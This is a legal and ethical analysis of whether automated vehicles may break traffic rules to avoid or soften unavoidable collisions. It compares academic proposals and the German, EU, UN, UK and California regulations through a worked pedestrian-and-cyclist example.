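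The role of fault is also unclear. In the Stanford HAI interview, Gerdes defends the approach by saying that the car resolves the conflict with the person who created it. But in the published principles, an imminent hazard can also arise from a falling object or a failure of the car itself. If the brakes fail as the car approaches a crossing, the people crossing on a green signal are the imminent hazard, although they have done nothing wrong. The car is not allowed to spare them by swerving towards a jaywalker. In effect, the principles protect people who are not already in the car's path, whoever is to blame. Gerdes doesn't make this argument, but the approach is defensible because a car can tell who is in its path much more reliably than who is at fault.

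### What the necessity defence requires

The legal basis for breaking a rule in an emergency is necessity. A defendant who pleads it admits breaking the law but argues that there was no reasonable alternative. D'Amato and colleagues take their version from Florida's standard jury instructions, which have six elements:

1. The defendant reasonably believed that there was a danger or emergency, and had not intentionally caused it.
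2. It threatened significant harm to the defendant or someone else.
3. The threat was real and imminent.
4. The defendant had no other reasonable way to avoid it.
5. The defendant committed the offence out of necessity, to avoid the danger.
6. The harm avoided outweighs the harm caused.

A car that crosses into an empty lane to miss two pedestrians meets these elements easily, because the only harm it causes is a broken rule. If the car could not see whether the lane was empty, the swerve might be negligent. A company whose car had helped to create the danger could struggle to meet the first element. D'Amato and colleagues sensibly reply that the car should avoid the pedestrians anyway, because losing a defence in court is better than hitting someone.

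They also cite a California case, *People v. Morris* (1987), and quote from it the remark that nobody should have to "bleed to death at the altar of the Vehicle Code". The case helps them less than the remark suggests, because the Appellate Division of the Superior Court of California held that a motorcyclist charged with reckless driving could not plead necessity on the ground that someone elsewhere needed medical help. The court said that allowing the defence would be to issue a "reckless driver's license". The worked case is very different, because the danger comes from the car itself and is over in about a second. Still, *Morris* shows that judges may refuse the defence even when somebody's health is at stake.

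*Leming v. Texas* (2016) concerns what the lane rule means. The rule, as the Texas State Prosecuting Attorney quotes it, closely follows the Uniform Vehicle Code. It requires drivers to stay in their lane as far as practical and to leave it only when this is safe. D'Amato and colleagues rely on a passage in *Leming* that says leaving the lane is not an offence when it is a prudent way to avoid a fallen branch or a cyclist who has strayed. Such a driver has broken no rule and so needs no defence.

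That opinion was never binding, as the Texas Court of Appeals pointed out, because fewer than half of the judges joined it. The judges who joined it thought that leaving a lane was an offence whenever staying in it was practical, even if nobody was put at risk. In November 2022 the state's highest criminal court rejected this reading in *State v. Hardin* (summarised by the Texas prosecutors' association, TDCAA, 2022). The driver's tyre had briefly touched the line between two lanes, and the court held that this was an offence only if the movement was also unsafe. These disputes have little to do with crashes. *Straightening out the FTMSL statute* (Abbott, 2024) describes failing to keep to a single lane as the most helpful traffic offence for enforcing drink-driving law.

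*Hardin* still matters for continued compliance, because if the code itself permits a safe departure from the lane, a car that must obey the code may also make one. How strict a rule of continued compliance is therefore depends partly on how each state words its code. Separate provisions usually govern a solid line that separates the car from oncoming traffic, so *Hardin* does not settle what the car may do in the worked case.

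### Treating traffic rules as costs

Gerdes used to take a looser view. In their 2015 chapter, Gerdes and Thornton proposed three ranked rules. The car should not hit a pedestrian or cyclist. It should not hit another vehicle, except to avoid breaking the first rule, and it should not hit anything else, except to avoid breaking the first two. They thought traffic rules might be better weighed against goals such as keeping traffic moving than treated as hard limits. People do roughly this when they roll through a stop sign or cross a double yellow line to pass a parked car. They simulated a car that came up behind an obstacle blocking its lane. The car stopped and stayed there when the lane boundaries were hard limits, but drove round the obstacle when crossing them was only penalized.

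If every manoeuvre ends in a collision, the planner converts the ranked rules into very large penalties and picks the manoeuvre with the lowest total. The pedestrians and the cyclist belong to the same protected class, so the result depends on whether the programmer sets one penalty for the whole class or one for each person. If the penalty is the same however many people in that class the car hits, the car brakes, because crossing the line would add a small extra penalty. If each person carries a separate penalty, hitting the two pedestrians counts twice as much as hitting the cyclist, and the car crosses the line, which gives her hardly any protection.

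By 2022 Gerdes had changed position. D'Amato and colleagues argue that anyone who treats the code as one consideration among many ignores the guidance in the rest of the law. Gerdes (2023) argues in *How Duty of Care Defines Society’s Top-Level Safety Requirement for Automated Vehicles* that the duty of care also answers the industry's question of how safe is safe enough.

### Ethical goal functions

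In a European proposal, *Ethics of automated vehicles*, Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021) instead doubt that either the present code or a longer list of exceptions can tell a car when to break a rule. They examined replies to a consultation by the Law Commission of England and Wales, which had 178 respondents and asked, among other things, whether automated cars should ever speed or mount the pavement. Even these fairly simple questions divided people. Some would never let a car speed, while others would allow it for a few seconds to finish overtaking. A majority would let a car mount the pavement as a last resort to avoid a collision, but a minority would never allow it. British law already protects a driver who goes onto a footpath to save a life or meet a similar emergency, but an automated car would still have to recognise which situations count.

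Reed and colleagues want governments to consult the public and then define an *ethical goal function*, a formula that scores the car's possible actions by how well they serve agreed values, with safety first. The car would pick the action with the highest score. The formula could take account of how the car behaves as well as the outcome, and countries could set different values and revise them as they gained experience. Reed and colleagues see serious problems in switching the function on only in exceptional situations, because nobody can describe those situations adequately in advance. Using the function all the time therefore has an advantage over continued compliance, which depends on the car correctly recognising an unavoidable collision.

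The group presented the idea to the United Nations forum on road traffic safety in March 2021. Leon Kester, a co-author, later worked with Gros and colleagues to try to derive such a function from the Dutch survey. Their model is far from something a parliament could enact.

Goal functions don't by themselves settle whether a car should keep obeying the traffic code. A parliament could give the code so much weight that the car would always obey it, or so little that the car would hit the cyclist. The proposal is mainly about who should decide, and it is persuasive on that point. Its weakness is that the car would be harder to predict, since a cyclist can learn a lane rule much more easily than a formula with many inputs.

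### Three versions of the worked case

It is easiest to see where these approaches differ by changing what is in the other lane.

If the lane is empty, the car can miss the pedestrians by crossing the line. D'Amato and colleagues use almost this example, with one pedestrian and a double yellow line, and conclude that the car may cross. Continued compliance does not forbid crossing, because it applies only when a collision is unavoidable, and here the car can avoid one. Evans and colleagues can therefore agree with critics who use such cases to show, correctly, that a car must be free to break traffic rules in an emergency.

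If the cyclist is in the lane, a car following either approach brakes and hits the pedestrians. Continued compliance rules out swerving because crossing the line would break a rule. D'Amato and colleagues rule it out because it would breach the duty of care to the cyclist, which would apply even if there were no line. Their reason better explains what would be wrong with hitting her, since she is just as entitled not to have a car steer into her on a narrow country lane with no markings.

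The two approaches part company when breaking a rule would soften a collision without preventing it. Suppose the car is driving close to a solid centre line, with its right-hand wheels on wet leaves, when the two pedestrians step out 12 m ahead and stop. Nobody is coming the other way. If the car keeps to its lane, it slows at an average of 5 m/s². If it drifts 40 cm over the line, all four wheels reach dry road and it averages 7 m/s². It hits the same two people either way. As before, 9.22 m remain once the brakes bite, so the impact speeds are

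in lane: *v*² = 13.89² − 2 × 5 × 9.22 ≈ 100.7, so *v* ≈ 10.0 m/s, or 36 km/h;

over the line: *v*² = 13.89² − 2 × 7 × 9.22 ≈ 63.9, so *v* ≈ 8.0 m/s, or 29 km/h.

Crossing the line would reduce the car's energy at impact by more than a third. But because the collision is unavoidable, a car required to keep obeying traffic rules in such cases must stay in its lane and hit the pedestrians at 36 km/h.

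| What is in the other lane | Continued compliance | Duty of care first | Rules as costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and crossing avoids the collision | Rule does not apply; car may cross | Cross | Cross |
| The cyclist | Brake in lane | Brake in lane | Depends on how the planner counts victims |
| Nothing, but crossing only softens the collision | Stay in lane and hit at 36 km/h | Cross and hit at 29 km/h | Cross and hit at 29 km/h |

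The published principles are slightly less clear about the wet leaves than the table suggests. The first condition for breaking a rule covers lessening a collision as well as avoiding it, which favours crossing. But the third condition requires that obeying the code would cause greater harm, and obeying would not cause greater harm if every collision counts as the same harm. The fourth step of the planner seems to resolve this in favour of crossing, because it requires the car to use all its steering and braking to lessen the collision and omits the earlier steps' requirement to obey the code. D'Amato and colleagues could remove the inconsistency by letting the car compare degrees of harm to the same people, while still forbidding it to trade one person's injury against another's.

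Continued compliance gives the wrong answer here, because nobody could complain of unfairness if the car broke the rule. No oncoming driver is relying on the line, and the pedestrians would be unlikely to object to being hit less hard. Continued compliance already allows the car to cross an empty lane when this would prevent a collision, so its defenders can't consistently object that the car might be mistaken about the lane being empty. If its sensors are good enough for that manoeuvre, they are good enough for a drift of 40 cm.

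A small change to the earlier ranked list (anyone hurt, code broken, greatest harm to one person) would fix the problem. The second entry would instead record whether the car endangers anyone who was not already in danger, and whether the code is broken would move to the end as a tie-breaker. With the cyclist in the other lane, braking scores (1, 0, 6.7, 0) and crossing scores (1, 1, 11.7, 1), so the car brakes. With the wet leaves, staying in lane scores (1, 0, 10.0, 0) and crossing scores (1, 0, 8.0, 1), so it crosses.

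### Shifting death onto someone else

Both approaches protect the cyclist absolutely, but the necessity defense may not, at least as Florida's jury instructions word it. It requires the harm avoided to outweigh the harm caused, and someone could argue that two deaths outweigh one.

Courts and legal scholars have mostly resisted this. Santoni de Sio's *Killing by Autonomous Vehicles and the Legal Doctrine of Necessity* (2017) lists a ban on intentional killing outside self-defence among the legal principles that might guide programmers. In *People v. Coffman and Marlow* (2004), the California Supreme Court said that a defendant may not decide to kill an innocent person to survive. But that case was about people saving themselves, whereas a driverless car would be choosing between strangers.

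*Self-driving Cars in Dilemmatic Situations* (Coca-Vila, 2017) discusses a much closer case, in which about ten young adults run recklessly into the road. The car could avoid them by swerving towards the hard shoulder, but it would almost certainly kill an elderly cyclist there. Coca-Vila, a criminal lawyer, concludes that the car must steer towards the group.

The reasoning depends on a distinction in continental criminal law. *Aggressive* necessity allows a person in danger to shift the harm onto an uninvolved person, but only to protect a substantially greater interest. It is based on solidarity, the idea that people owe one another limited sacrifices in an emergency. A hiker caught in a storm may damage a stranger's hut to survive, but nobody is required to give up their life for a stranger. *Defensive* necessity allows the person in danger to shift the harm onto whoever carelessly caused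 it, and the test is easier to meet. The young adults caused the danger, and none of their lives is worth more than the cyclist's, so they must bear the harm.

Coca-Vila refuses to add the ten people's lives together, because no single person stands to lose ten lives and so no one's interest is larger than the cyclist's. Similarly, a thousand people's interest in not being stung by jellyfish would not outweigh one person's interest in not drowning. The example is convincing, but it compares a death with trivial harms rather than with ten deaths.

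The traffic code also matters in this theory. In a footnote, Coca-Vila considers a driver who has lost control on a motorway and could cross into another lane, hitting a different victim. Crossing seems unacceptable, because lanes give people a settled expectation of where the danger will fall. If the car were instead heading for a group of people walking about on an open road, none of them would have a better claim to be spared. So even if the two pedestrians in the worked case were blameless toddlers, the lanes would still count against steering into the cyclist. This is a good reason to keep obeying the rules when changing lanes would change the victim, but not a reason to stay in lane on the wet leaves.

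Necessity can justify shifting a smaller harm onto someone else. In another of Coca-Vila's cases, a car is about to kill a motorcyclist who has no helmet. It could change lanes and hit a well-protected motorcyclist, who would suffer only mild injuries. Coca-Vila thinks it should, because a life vastly outweighs a slight injury, but not if the second rider would break a bone. D'Amato and colleagues would forbid the manoeuvre altogether. They are probably right about motorcyclists, since there is no guarantee that a rider hit by a car will suffer only bruises. But if the car could save the two pedestrians by clipping the bumper of an oncoming lorry and jolting its driver, a rule forbidding this would protect the lorry driver too much.

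Lawyers disagree about whether the number of deaths is relevant. Von Ungern-Sternberg (2017), in *Autonomous Driving*, argues that under human rights law a state may, but need not, require cars to minimise deaths. States already distribute risks of death in advance, for example through vaccination programmes and waiting lists for organs, and this does not violate human dignity if the distribution is fair. A rule that minimises deaths doesn't treat anyone's life as less valuable, because chance determines who ends up in the smaller group. The state could instead forbid cars to leave their lanes in a crash, which would make them more predictable.

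This seems the better view of extreme cases such as the ten schoolchildren, and of who should decide them. Coca-Vila and von Ungern-Sternberg disagree about what the rule should be, but neither would let the manufacturer choose it. Under the present law of necessity, a company that programmed its cars to kill one person to save two would take a considerable legal risk.

### Whether a programmed choice can be an emergency response

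Necessity developed as a defence for people surprised by an emergency, but a software developer may have months to decide what the car will do. Coca-Vila observes that nobody can dismiss the resulting decision as an instinctive reaction. Von Ungern-Sternberg similarly notes that a crash program sets a general rule for tragic choices, whereas a driver makes one choice in a fraction of a second.

Programming a manoeuvre in advance makes no difference to whether an emergency justifies it. A justification depends on whether the act was right in the circumstances, while an excuse depends on whether it is fair to blame the person who did it. The emergency exists when the car acts, even though the instruction is older. Similarly, a railway signalman who diverts a runaway train according to a contingency plan is still responding to an emergency. An instruction to cross an empty lane when a collision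 is imminent, or to drift over the line to soften an impact, makes the car do only what any driver would be justified in doing at that moment.

In the cyclist's case, as with the driverless bus, an excuse that might cover a panicking human driver would not cover the developer. If hitting the cyclist cannot be justified, the developer has no defense for programming a car to do it. The law may therefore hold the car to a stricter standard than a human driver.

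A developer who plans for a collision in advance may also find it harder to show that there was no reasonable alternative. A driver who notices pedestrians too late can no longer choose a speed that would have let the car stop in time, but a developer could have set that speed for every street with people standing at the kerb. A prosecutor might well ask why the company programmed the car for the collision instead of programming it to approach more slowly.

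A public rule made in advance could change who has to bear a danger. Coca-Vila imagines a car whose passenger can be saved only by steering into an emergency braking lane, a strip of sand that stops runaway vehicles, where two children are playing. He concludes that the car must take the lane and kill them, because the road had already been designed to send runaway vehicles there. This is hard to believe, because the people who built the lane presumably assumed it would be empty, and a plan made on that assumption doesn't justify running over children.

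Lawmakers could make a much less troubling rule in advance. In von Ungern-Sternberg's example, a car might learn from human drivers that it may cross a solid line to get round an obstacle if this endangers nobody, and lawyers could then approve that rule. A statute could extend the same permission to cases where crossing the line would make a collision less severe. The company would then no longer have to admit an offence and hope that a court accepted its defence.

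## Checking the rule against vehicle regulations

A driverless car needs official permission before it can carry passengers, and the conditions usually include some duty to obey the traffic code. Germany and the European Union (EU) also regulate what the car may do when injury is unavoidable. No driverless-car law in Germany, the EU, the UK or California requires outright that the car keep obeying traffic rules when a collision is unavoidable, and a car that strictly did so might not satisfy the German law.

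### Germany

Germany's Road Traffic Act (Bundesministerium der Justiz, *Straßenverkehrsgesetz*, 1909) has covered driverless cars since 2021. A car may drive itself in approved areas while a *technical supervisor*, who need not watch it constantly, is available to approve manoeuvres or switch it off. Under Section 1e, as summarised in English in the Library of Congress's *Germany* (2021), the car must "independently comply with the traffic regulations" and have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce damage.

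If the car can only choose between harming a person and harming something else, such as a parked van, the system must give "the highest priority to the protection of human life". If the car can only choose whose life to endanger, the system must not use "any further weighting on the basis of personal characteristics". The Library of Congress gives age, sex, and physical or mental constitution as examples of such characteristics, though the act doesn't list any.

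These provisions rule out the example ranking in Evans and colleagues' 2020 paper, which puts pedestrians under 18 first and those over 65 second. Developers may still consider how many people would be hit, because the number of people is not a personal characteristic. Section 1e therefore neither forbids nor requires a developer to program a vehicle to hit one cyclist instead of two pedestrians.

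Section 1e lists the duty to obey the code and the duty to have an accident-avoidance system in the same item, without ranking them. A more detailed ordinance, the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), comes closer to an answer. It treats compliance with the law as part of the driving task and requires the car to give everyone's safety the highest priority in that task. The car must avoid a collision if it can do so by emergency braking, or by a swerve that endangers neither its passengers nor anyone outside. The ordinance does not add that the swerve must be lawful.

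This is much closer to D'Amato and colleagues' duty of care than to continued compliance. The ordinance does not expressly forbid a swerve that endangers someone, but a manufacturer would be unwise to rely on that omission. Its list of ways to avoid a collision does not include such a swerve, and a car can get an operating permit only if its operation does not endanger life or limb.

The ordinance also covers cars that could save their passengers' lives only by endangering someone else's. Such a car may not treat other people's protection as less important than its passengers'. That would make it hard to get approval for "threshold egoism", the profile under which a car favours its passengers up to a point. The clause does not forbid the reverse, so a car that always put its passengers last would not breach it.

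### Stopping when the code blocks the way

German law has a separate rule for a car that can continue only by breaking traffic law. The car must enter a *minimal-risk state*, which means stopping in the safest place it can and switching on its hazard lights. It then proposes a manoeuvre to the technical supervisor, who decides whether to allow it. If a double-parked van blocks the lane beside a solid line, the car must therefore stop and wait for approval under German law, whereas D'Amato and colleagues would let it go round the van without approval.

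The rule concerns how a journey continues, so it should not be read as a ban on breaking rules in an emergency. In the worked case, the car has about a second, which is too short for anyone to approve anything. The explanatory memorandum of the Deutscher Bundestag, the German parliament, supports this narrower reading. It describes a car that stops at the next opportunity, depending on how serious the problem is, rather than braking as if in an emergency.

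German law also requires the car to check any manoeuvre its supervisor orders, and not carry it out if it would endanger other road users or uninvolved people. So even a human instruction should not be able to send the car into the cyclist.

The ordinance supplies some of the numbers that traffic codes leave out. When the car predicts what others will do, it must assume that a moving vehicle can brake at up to 10 m/s². This affects following distance. At 50 km/h, the car in the worked case needed a gap of 2.8 m behind a vehicle with equally good brakes. If the vehicle ahead can brake at 10 m/s² and the car only at 8 m/s², the gap has to be

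2.78 + (13.89² / 2) × (1/8 − 1/10) ≈ 5.2 m.

Where other road users have priority, such as at a pedestrian crossing, the car must keep its calculated time to collision with them above three seconds, unless the manufacturer justifies and documents a lower figure. At 50 km/h, a car travels almost 42 m in three seconds. If the two pedestrians had been on a crossing 12 m ahead, the car would have been 0.9 s away from them. The manufacturer would then have had to explain the car's speed before the question of swerving came up.

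A recent revision did not change the wording on unavoidable harm. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Fünften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2026), a bill to amend the act, lets an EU approval replace the German operating permit but leaves the paragraph on accident avoidance as it was. The Deutscher Bundestag (2026) passed the bill in March with some changes. All the conditions in section 1e must be met, so under the German text a car with EU approval must still meet the German requirements on accident avoidance. EU law may limit how far Germany can insist on this.

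Courts have had few chances to interpret these provisions. The German parliament's research service found in its May 2026 paper *Autonomes Fahren* that manufacturers had not yet introduced driverless cars in Germany in significant numbers.

### EU and UN approval rules

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the conditions for approving the driving system of a fully automated vehicle throughout the EU. It is in force and was most recently amended by *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026). According to ERTICO's *New EU rules for automated valet parking* (2026), the amendment is meant to bring self-parking cars to the mass market, so it has little to do with collision dilemmas.

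The 2022 regulation requires the car to obey the traffic rules of the country it drives in. In an emergency, the car must brake or steer to avoid reasonably foreseeable collisions and to minimise the risk to people inside and outside it. Its provisions on unavoidable danger to life closely resemble Germany's. The system may not weight people by personal characteristics or prioritise people inside the car over those outside. It should also take account of road users' vulnerability.

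The EU regulation does not include the German condition that a swerve must endanger nobody else, so it leaves the manufacturer more freedom in the worked case. The pedestrians and the cyclist are all vulnerable, so the manufacturer cannot choose between them on that basis. It could defend either choice as minimising risk, since braking limits the largest harm to any one person and swerving limits the total harm.

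For now the regulation affects few cars. *Autonomes Fahren* reports that the EU allows approval of driverless vehicles only in small series of up to 1,500. The Commission chose this limit partly because few such vehicles were available anyway.

UN Regulation No. 185, on automated driving systems, will apply more widely. It covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles. According to the regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the UN's vehicle forum adopted it at its session of 22–26 June 2026. A new UN regulation takes effect at least six months after governments receive notice of it, so this one was not yet in force in early December. It harmonises vehicle approval, but each country will still write its own traffic code.

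An older UN regulation, No. 157, has the strictest lane rule. Adopted in 2020, it covers systems that keep a car in its lane on a motorway while the driver stays ready to take over. In its original form, it allowed the car to swerve in an emergency but not to cross the lane marking. This is stricter than continued compliance because it applied even when crossing would have avoided the collision. Héder proposes almost the same rule for all automated cars. The rule was easier to justify on the roads the UN wrote it for, which have a barrier between the carriageways and no pedestrians or cyclists.

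The worked case could hardly arise on such a road. *Autonomes Fahren* reports that Mercedes-Benz and BMW, which had approval for cars of this type in Germany, announced in early 2026 that they would stop offering them because of high costs and low demand.

### The United Kingdom

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, obedience to traffic rules is a matter of degree. To pass the Act's self-driving test, a vehicle must be able to travel "safely and legally" without anyone monitoring it. It travels legally if it has an "acceptably low risk" of committing a traffic infraction. The Act contains no list of exceptions and no rule on how to distribute unavoidable harm.

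Because the test is about risk, a car's behaviour in a dilemma barely affects the result. If a fleet committed one infraction in ten million miles because a car crossed a line to soften a crash, that would hardly change an assessment based on how often the fleet speeds or runs red lights. A manufacturer would have about the same chance of passing whether it adopted continued compliance or rejected it.

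A statement of safety principles could give more guidance. Ministers must write one, and the authorities must take it into account when they apply the test. Under the Act, its aims must include making autonomous vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. A careful driver would surely cross an empty lane to avoid two pedestrians. It is much less clear what such a driver would do about the cyclist, since people in that position mostly react without deciding. The principles could include a rule for such cases, and Parliament would have a chance to object to it, as it would not if the choice were left to a company.

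The Act became law in May 2024, but most of it needs further regulations before it can operate. In 2025 the government was aiming to start the full authorisation scheme in the second half of 2027.

### California

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits to test and deploy driverless cars. Under the DMV's 2018 rules, a company that wanted a deployment permit had to certify that its cars were "capable of complying with all the rules of the road", according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a hearing.

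The 2018 rule requires compliance except "when necessary to enhance the safety" of the car's occupants or other road users. The DMV rewrote much of its regulation in April 2026, but the Assembly's account of the changes does not mention any removal of this exception.

The exception clearly covers a swerve into an empty lane and the 40 cm drift off the wet leaves, which continued compliance forbids. It is much less clear whether it covers swerving into the cyclist. Hitting her would enhance the safety of two road users but endanger a third, and the exception does not require the car to take into account the person it endangers, so a literal reading might permit the swerve. It would be better to read the exception as covering only manoeuvres that endanger nobody new, because any reckless swerve makes *someone* safer.

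California has no equivalent of the German provisions on unavoidable harm. A company that can certify compliance is largely free to choose between the pedestrians and the cyclist, subject to the ordinary law on negligence and necessity.

### A notice instead of a ticket

A driverless car has no driver to ticket. Since 1 July 2026, a police officer in California who sees one apparently break a traffic rule may instead issue a Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance to the manufacturer. According to the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), the officer may tell the car's remote operator that a notice is coming, then leaves it with the registration and insurance papers in the car or gives it to a company representative who comes to the scene. If there was no traffic stop, the officer sends it to the company.

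The manufacturer must pass the notice on to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it. The deadline is 24 hours if the officer marked the notice for priority review because the driving reasonably seemed to put others at risk of injury. If the manufacturer misses the deadline, the DMV may restrict, suspend or revoke its permit.

A driver who gets a ticket pays a fine, and a driver with enough violations loses the licence. The notice has no set penalty, and according to the Assembly's paper, it is unclear what, if anything, the DMV will do after receiving one. So a company faces a definite sanction for failing to report a violation but not for the violation itself. The DMV's announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), says the police can "cite AV companies for moving violations", which makes the notice sound more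 like a ticket than it is.

The procedure also depends heavily on the company's honesty. The police do not have to send the DMV a copy of the notice, and the Assembly's paper says it is unclear how they could confirm with the DMV that the notice arrived. This is a real weakness, given what happened with Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. In October 2023 a human driver struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged her 20 feet. The DMV revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had misrepresented the crash by pausing the video before the dragging began.

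After a notice, the DMV can at least request video and data on the car's speed, its braking and steering commands, and its distance from anything in its path. That evidence could show that a car crossed a double yellow line to avoid hitting two pedestrians, which an officer across the street might not have seen.

Companies must also report some hard braking by cars that are still being tested. An event counts if the car brakes at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second and loses at least 3 m/s, on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more. The car in the worked case brakes at 8 m/s² for about 0.9 s and loses 7.2 m/s. If it were a test car on such a road, the company would have to report the braking even if the pedestrians jumped clear. Many such reports from one street could show that a company's cars approach people there too fast, which is the pedestrians' best complaint in the worked case.

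Germany relies more on checking the car beforehand. The Federal Motor Transport Authority can require the manufacturer to give it access to software and algorithms, so it could find a rule that favours hitting the cyclist before any car has used it. The authority must withdraw a permit if the cars no longer meet section 1e. The operator must also store data whenever a car has an accident or near miss, or makes an unplanned swerve or lane change.

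### Restricting a company's fleet

Until April 2026, the DMV's only formal sanctions were to suspend or revoke a company's permit. When Cruise's cars blocked emergency vehicles in August 2023, the DMV had to persuade the company to halve its fleet. The DMV can now limit how many cars a company operates, restrict them to certain hours, weather and types of road, or require a human in the car.

The DMV had already taken action over how a car drove under the old rules. According to the California State Assembly, a Pony.ai test car hit a centre divider and a traffic sign in October 2021 after a rounding error shut down its driving system. The DMV revoked the company's permit and reinstated it by late 2022, on condition that a safety driver was in the car. The new rules would let the DMV impose that condition immediately.

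The DMV may restrict a company when public safety requires it, even if no one has been injured. To have a restriction lifted, the company submits data on how it has dealt with the problem. A company that can lose the use of part of its fleet or its access to a type of road has a strong commercial reason to make its cars obey the code.

That pressure could affect dilemmas too. If a car brakes in its lane and hits the pedestrians, an officer may have no violation to record, unless the car was speeding. If it crosses the line and hits them less hard, the company has a recorded violation to explain. A cautious company might therefore have its cars keep obeying traffic rules, even though California's regulations do not require this. The DMV could reduce this pressure by announcing that it will not hold a violation against a company if breaking the rule made a collision less severe and endangered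 nobody else.

### The worked case under each regime

The table applies the four regimes to the three versions of the worked case. The UN regulation is missing because it was not yet in force.

| | Lane empty, crossing avoids the collision | Cyclist in the lane | Lane empty, crossing only softens the collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Germany** | Must cross | Brake, on the natural reading | Probably cross |
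| **EU** | Must cross | Manufacturer chooses, but not by personal characteristics | Probably cross |
| **UK** | Probably cross | No specific rule | Probably cross |
| **California** | May cross | Unclear; largely the manufacturer's choice | May cross |

Germany gives the cyclist the clearest protection, but it does so because a swerve would endanger her, not because it would break a rule. In the last column, the German duty to reduce damage favours crossing. The duty to obey the code weighs against it, but a car that hits two people harder than necessary hardly seems to give their safety the highest priority.

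The bus lane case is a bigger problem for continued compliance, because a strictly compliant car hits two pedestrians to avoid scraping an unoccupied van. German law requires the car to put human life above property, so a manufacturer that programmed this response would have difficulty making the required declaration that the car meets section 1e.

California has the broadest safety exception. The UK leaves the most to future rules, and the EU leaves manufacturers a choice within limits. None of the four specifies whether a large enough difference in numbers, such as ten schoolchildren against one cyclist, could justify endangering someone who was safe.

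A manufacturer that wants to sell the same car everywhere could let it break the traffic code to avoid or soften a collision, as long as doing so does not endanger anyone who was not already in danger. This policy appears to satisfy all four regimes, and it follows from the amended ranked list.

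## Claims by the injured person against the manufacturer, operator or insurer

A company can owe damages to a person hit by a car that met every condition of its permit. Suppose the car in the worked case crosses the centre line because its software favours the larger group, and seriously injures the cyclist. In the United States, she generally has to prove that a company was at fault or that its product was defective. In Germany and Great Britain, she may be able to recover damages from the car's keeper or insurer without proving either.

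### Whom the cyclist sues

With no driver to sue, the injured person can sue the fleet operator, the developer of the driving system and the carmaker, though one company may fill more than one of these roles. In *Get way more money on your Waymo cases*, the Californian injury lawyer Cowan (2026) recommends suing on several grounds at once. These include negligence, which concerns conduct such as how the company tested, deployed and monitored its cars, and product liability, which concerns the driving system itself and which Cowan considers harder to prove.

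The injured cyclist can probably take her case to a jury. Waymo's terms of use send its customers' injury claims to a private arbitrator instead of a court. According to Baller Alert's *Robotaxi Lawsuits*, a California appeals court held an injured Cruise passenger to a similar term in July 2026, in *Wilkins v. Cruise*. Cowan points out that such terms do not bind a cyclist who has no account. If she has the app on her phone, she might first have to argue that the terms she accepted for taxi rides do not cover a collision on her bicycle.

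### Breaking a safety rule as proof of fault

To win in negligence, the cyclist must prove that the company owed her a duty of care, breached it, and caused her injuries by doing so. Breach is often the hardest of these to prove. A doctrine called *negligence per se* makes it easier by treating a violation of a safety rule as fault. In California, a court presumes negligence if the defendant broke a statute meant to prevent that kind of injury and to protect people like the plaintiff, and the violation caused the injury.

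The cyclist easily meets these conditions. The rule against crossing the centre line exists largely to prevent head-on collisions, and she was riding lawfully on the side it protects. In the bus lane case, the van's owner could not have used the broken rule this way, because lawmakers did not write it to protect parked vans. The doctrine is therefore close to the narrower version of continued compliance, which forbids a car to break a rule that protects the person it would hit.

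Bay Area Bicycle Law's *Complaint for Monetary and Punitive Damages* (2025) alleges negligence per se against Waymo on behalf of Jenifer Hanki, a San Francisco cyclist. According to the complaint, a driverless Waymo stopped in a no-stopping zone beside a bicycle lane in February 2025, and a passenger opened a door into her path. A second Waymo was moving into the lane at the same moment, leaving her no room to get round. She hit the door, and the impact threw her against the second car. The complaint, whose claims are not court findings, cites rules on stopping, opening doors and bicycle lanes, and argues that they exist to prevent collisions like hers.

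A company can rebut the presumption by showing that the violation was excused. California excuses a violation if the defendant did what a person of ordinary prudence, who wanted to obey the law, might have done in the circumstances. Hanki's lawyers anticipate this defence by alleging that Waymo did not act as such a person might have. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, also excuses a violation when compliance would have created a greater risk of physical harm. The classic example is *Tedla v. Ellman* (1939), in which two people walked along a New York highway on the side the statute forbade, because traffic was much heavier on the other side. A car hit them, and the court held that breaking the rule did not automatically make them negligent.

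Whether obeying the rule was riskier in the worked case depends on how a court measures risk. If it adds up the changes in velocity, compliance looks worse, because braking totals 13.4 and crossing the line 11.7. If it considers only the worst-off person, compliance looks much better, at 6.7 against 11.7. The Restatement's wording doesn't settle which measure to use. *Tedla* gives the company little help, because the walkers broke the rule mainly to protect themselves and did not shift the danger to anyone else. It is also hard to imagine a prudent, law-abiding driver steering into a cyclist in plain view.

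### The sudden emergency defence

California also recognises a defence of *sudden emergency*. *CACI No. 452. Sudden Emergency* (Judicial Council of California, 2025), a standard jury instruction, requires the defendant to prove that someone was in actual or apparent danger of immediate injury, that the defendant did not cause the emergency, and that it acted as a reasonably careful person would have. The defence can succeed even if it later appears that a different action would have been safer. Danger to other people counts, so the company could rely on the danger to the pedestrians. Some other states have restricted or abolished the defence.

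*Abdulkadhim v. Wu* (2020) seems to help the company, because the court held that it was irrelevant to the defence whether a driver's lane change had endangered anyone else. The law firm Severson & Werson summarises what appears to be the same case, in which a driver on a freeway changed lanes to avoid a stopped car and the driver behind saw the stopped car too late. But the first driver did not steer into anyone. The ruling concerns what counts as an emergency, and the company would still have to prove that its car responded with reasonable care.

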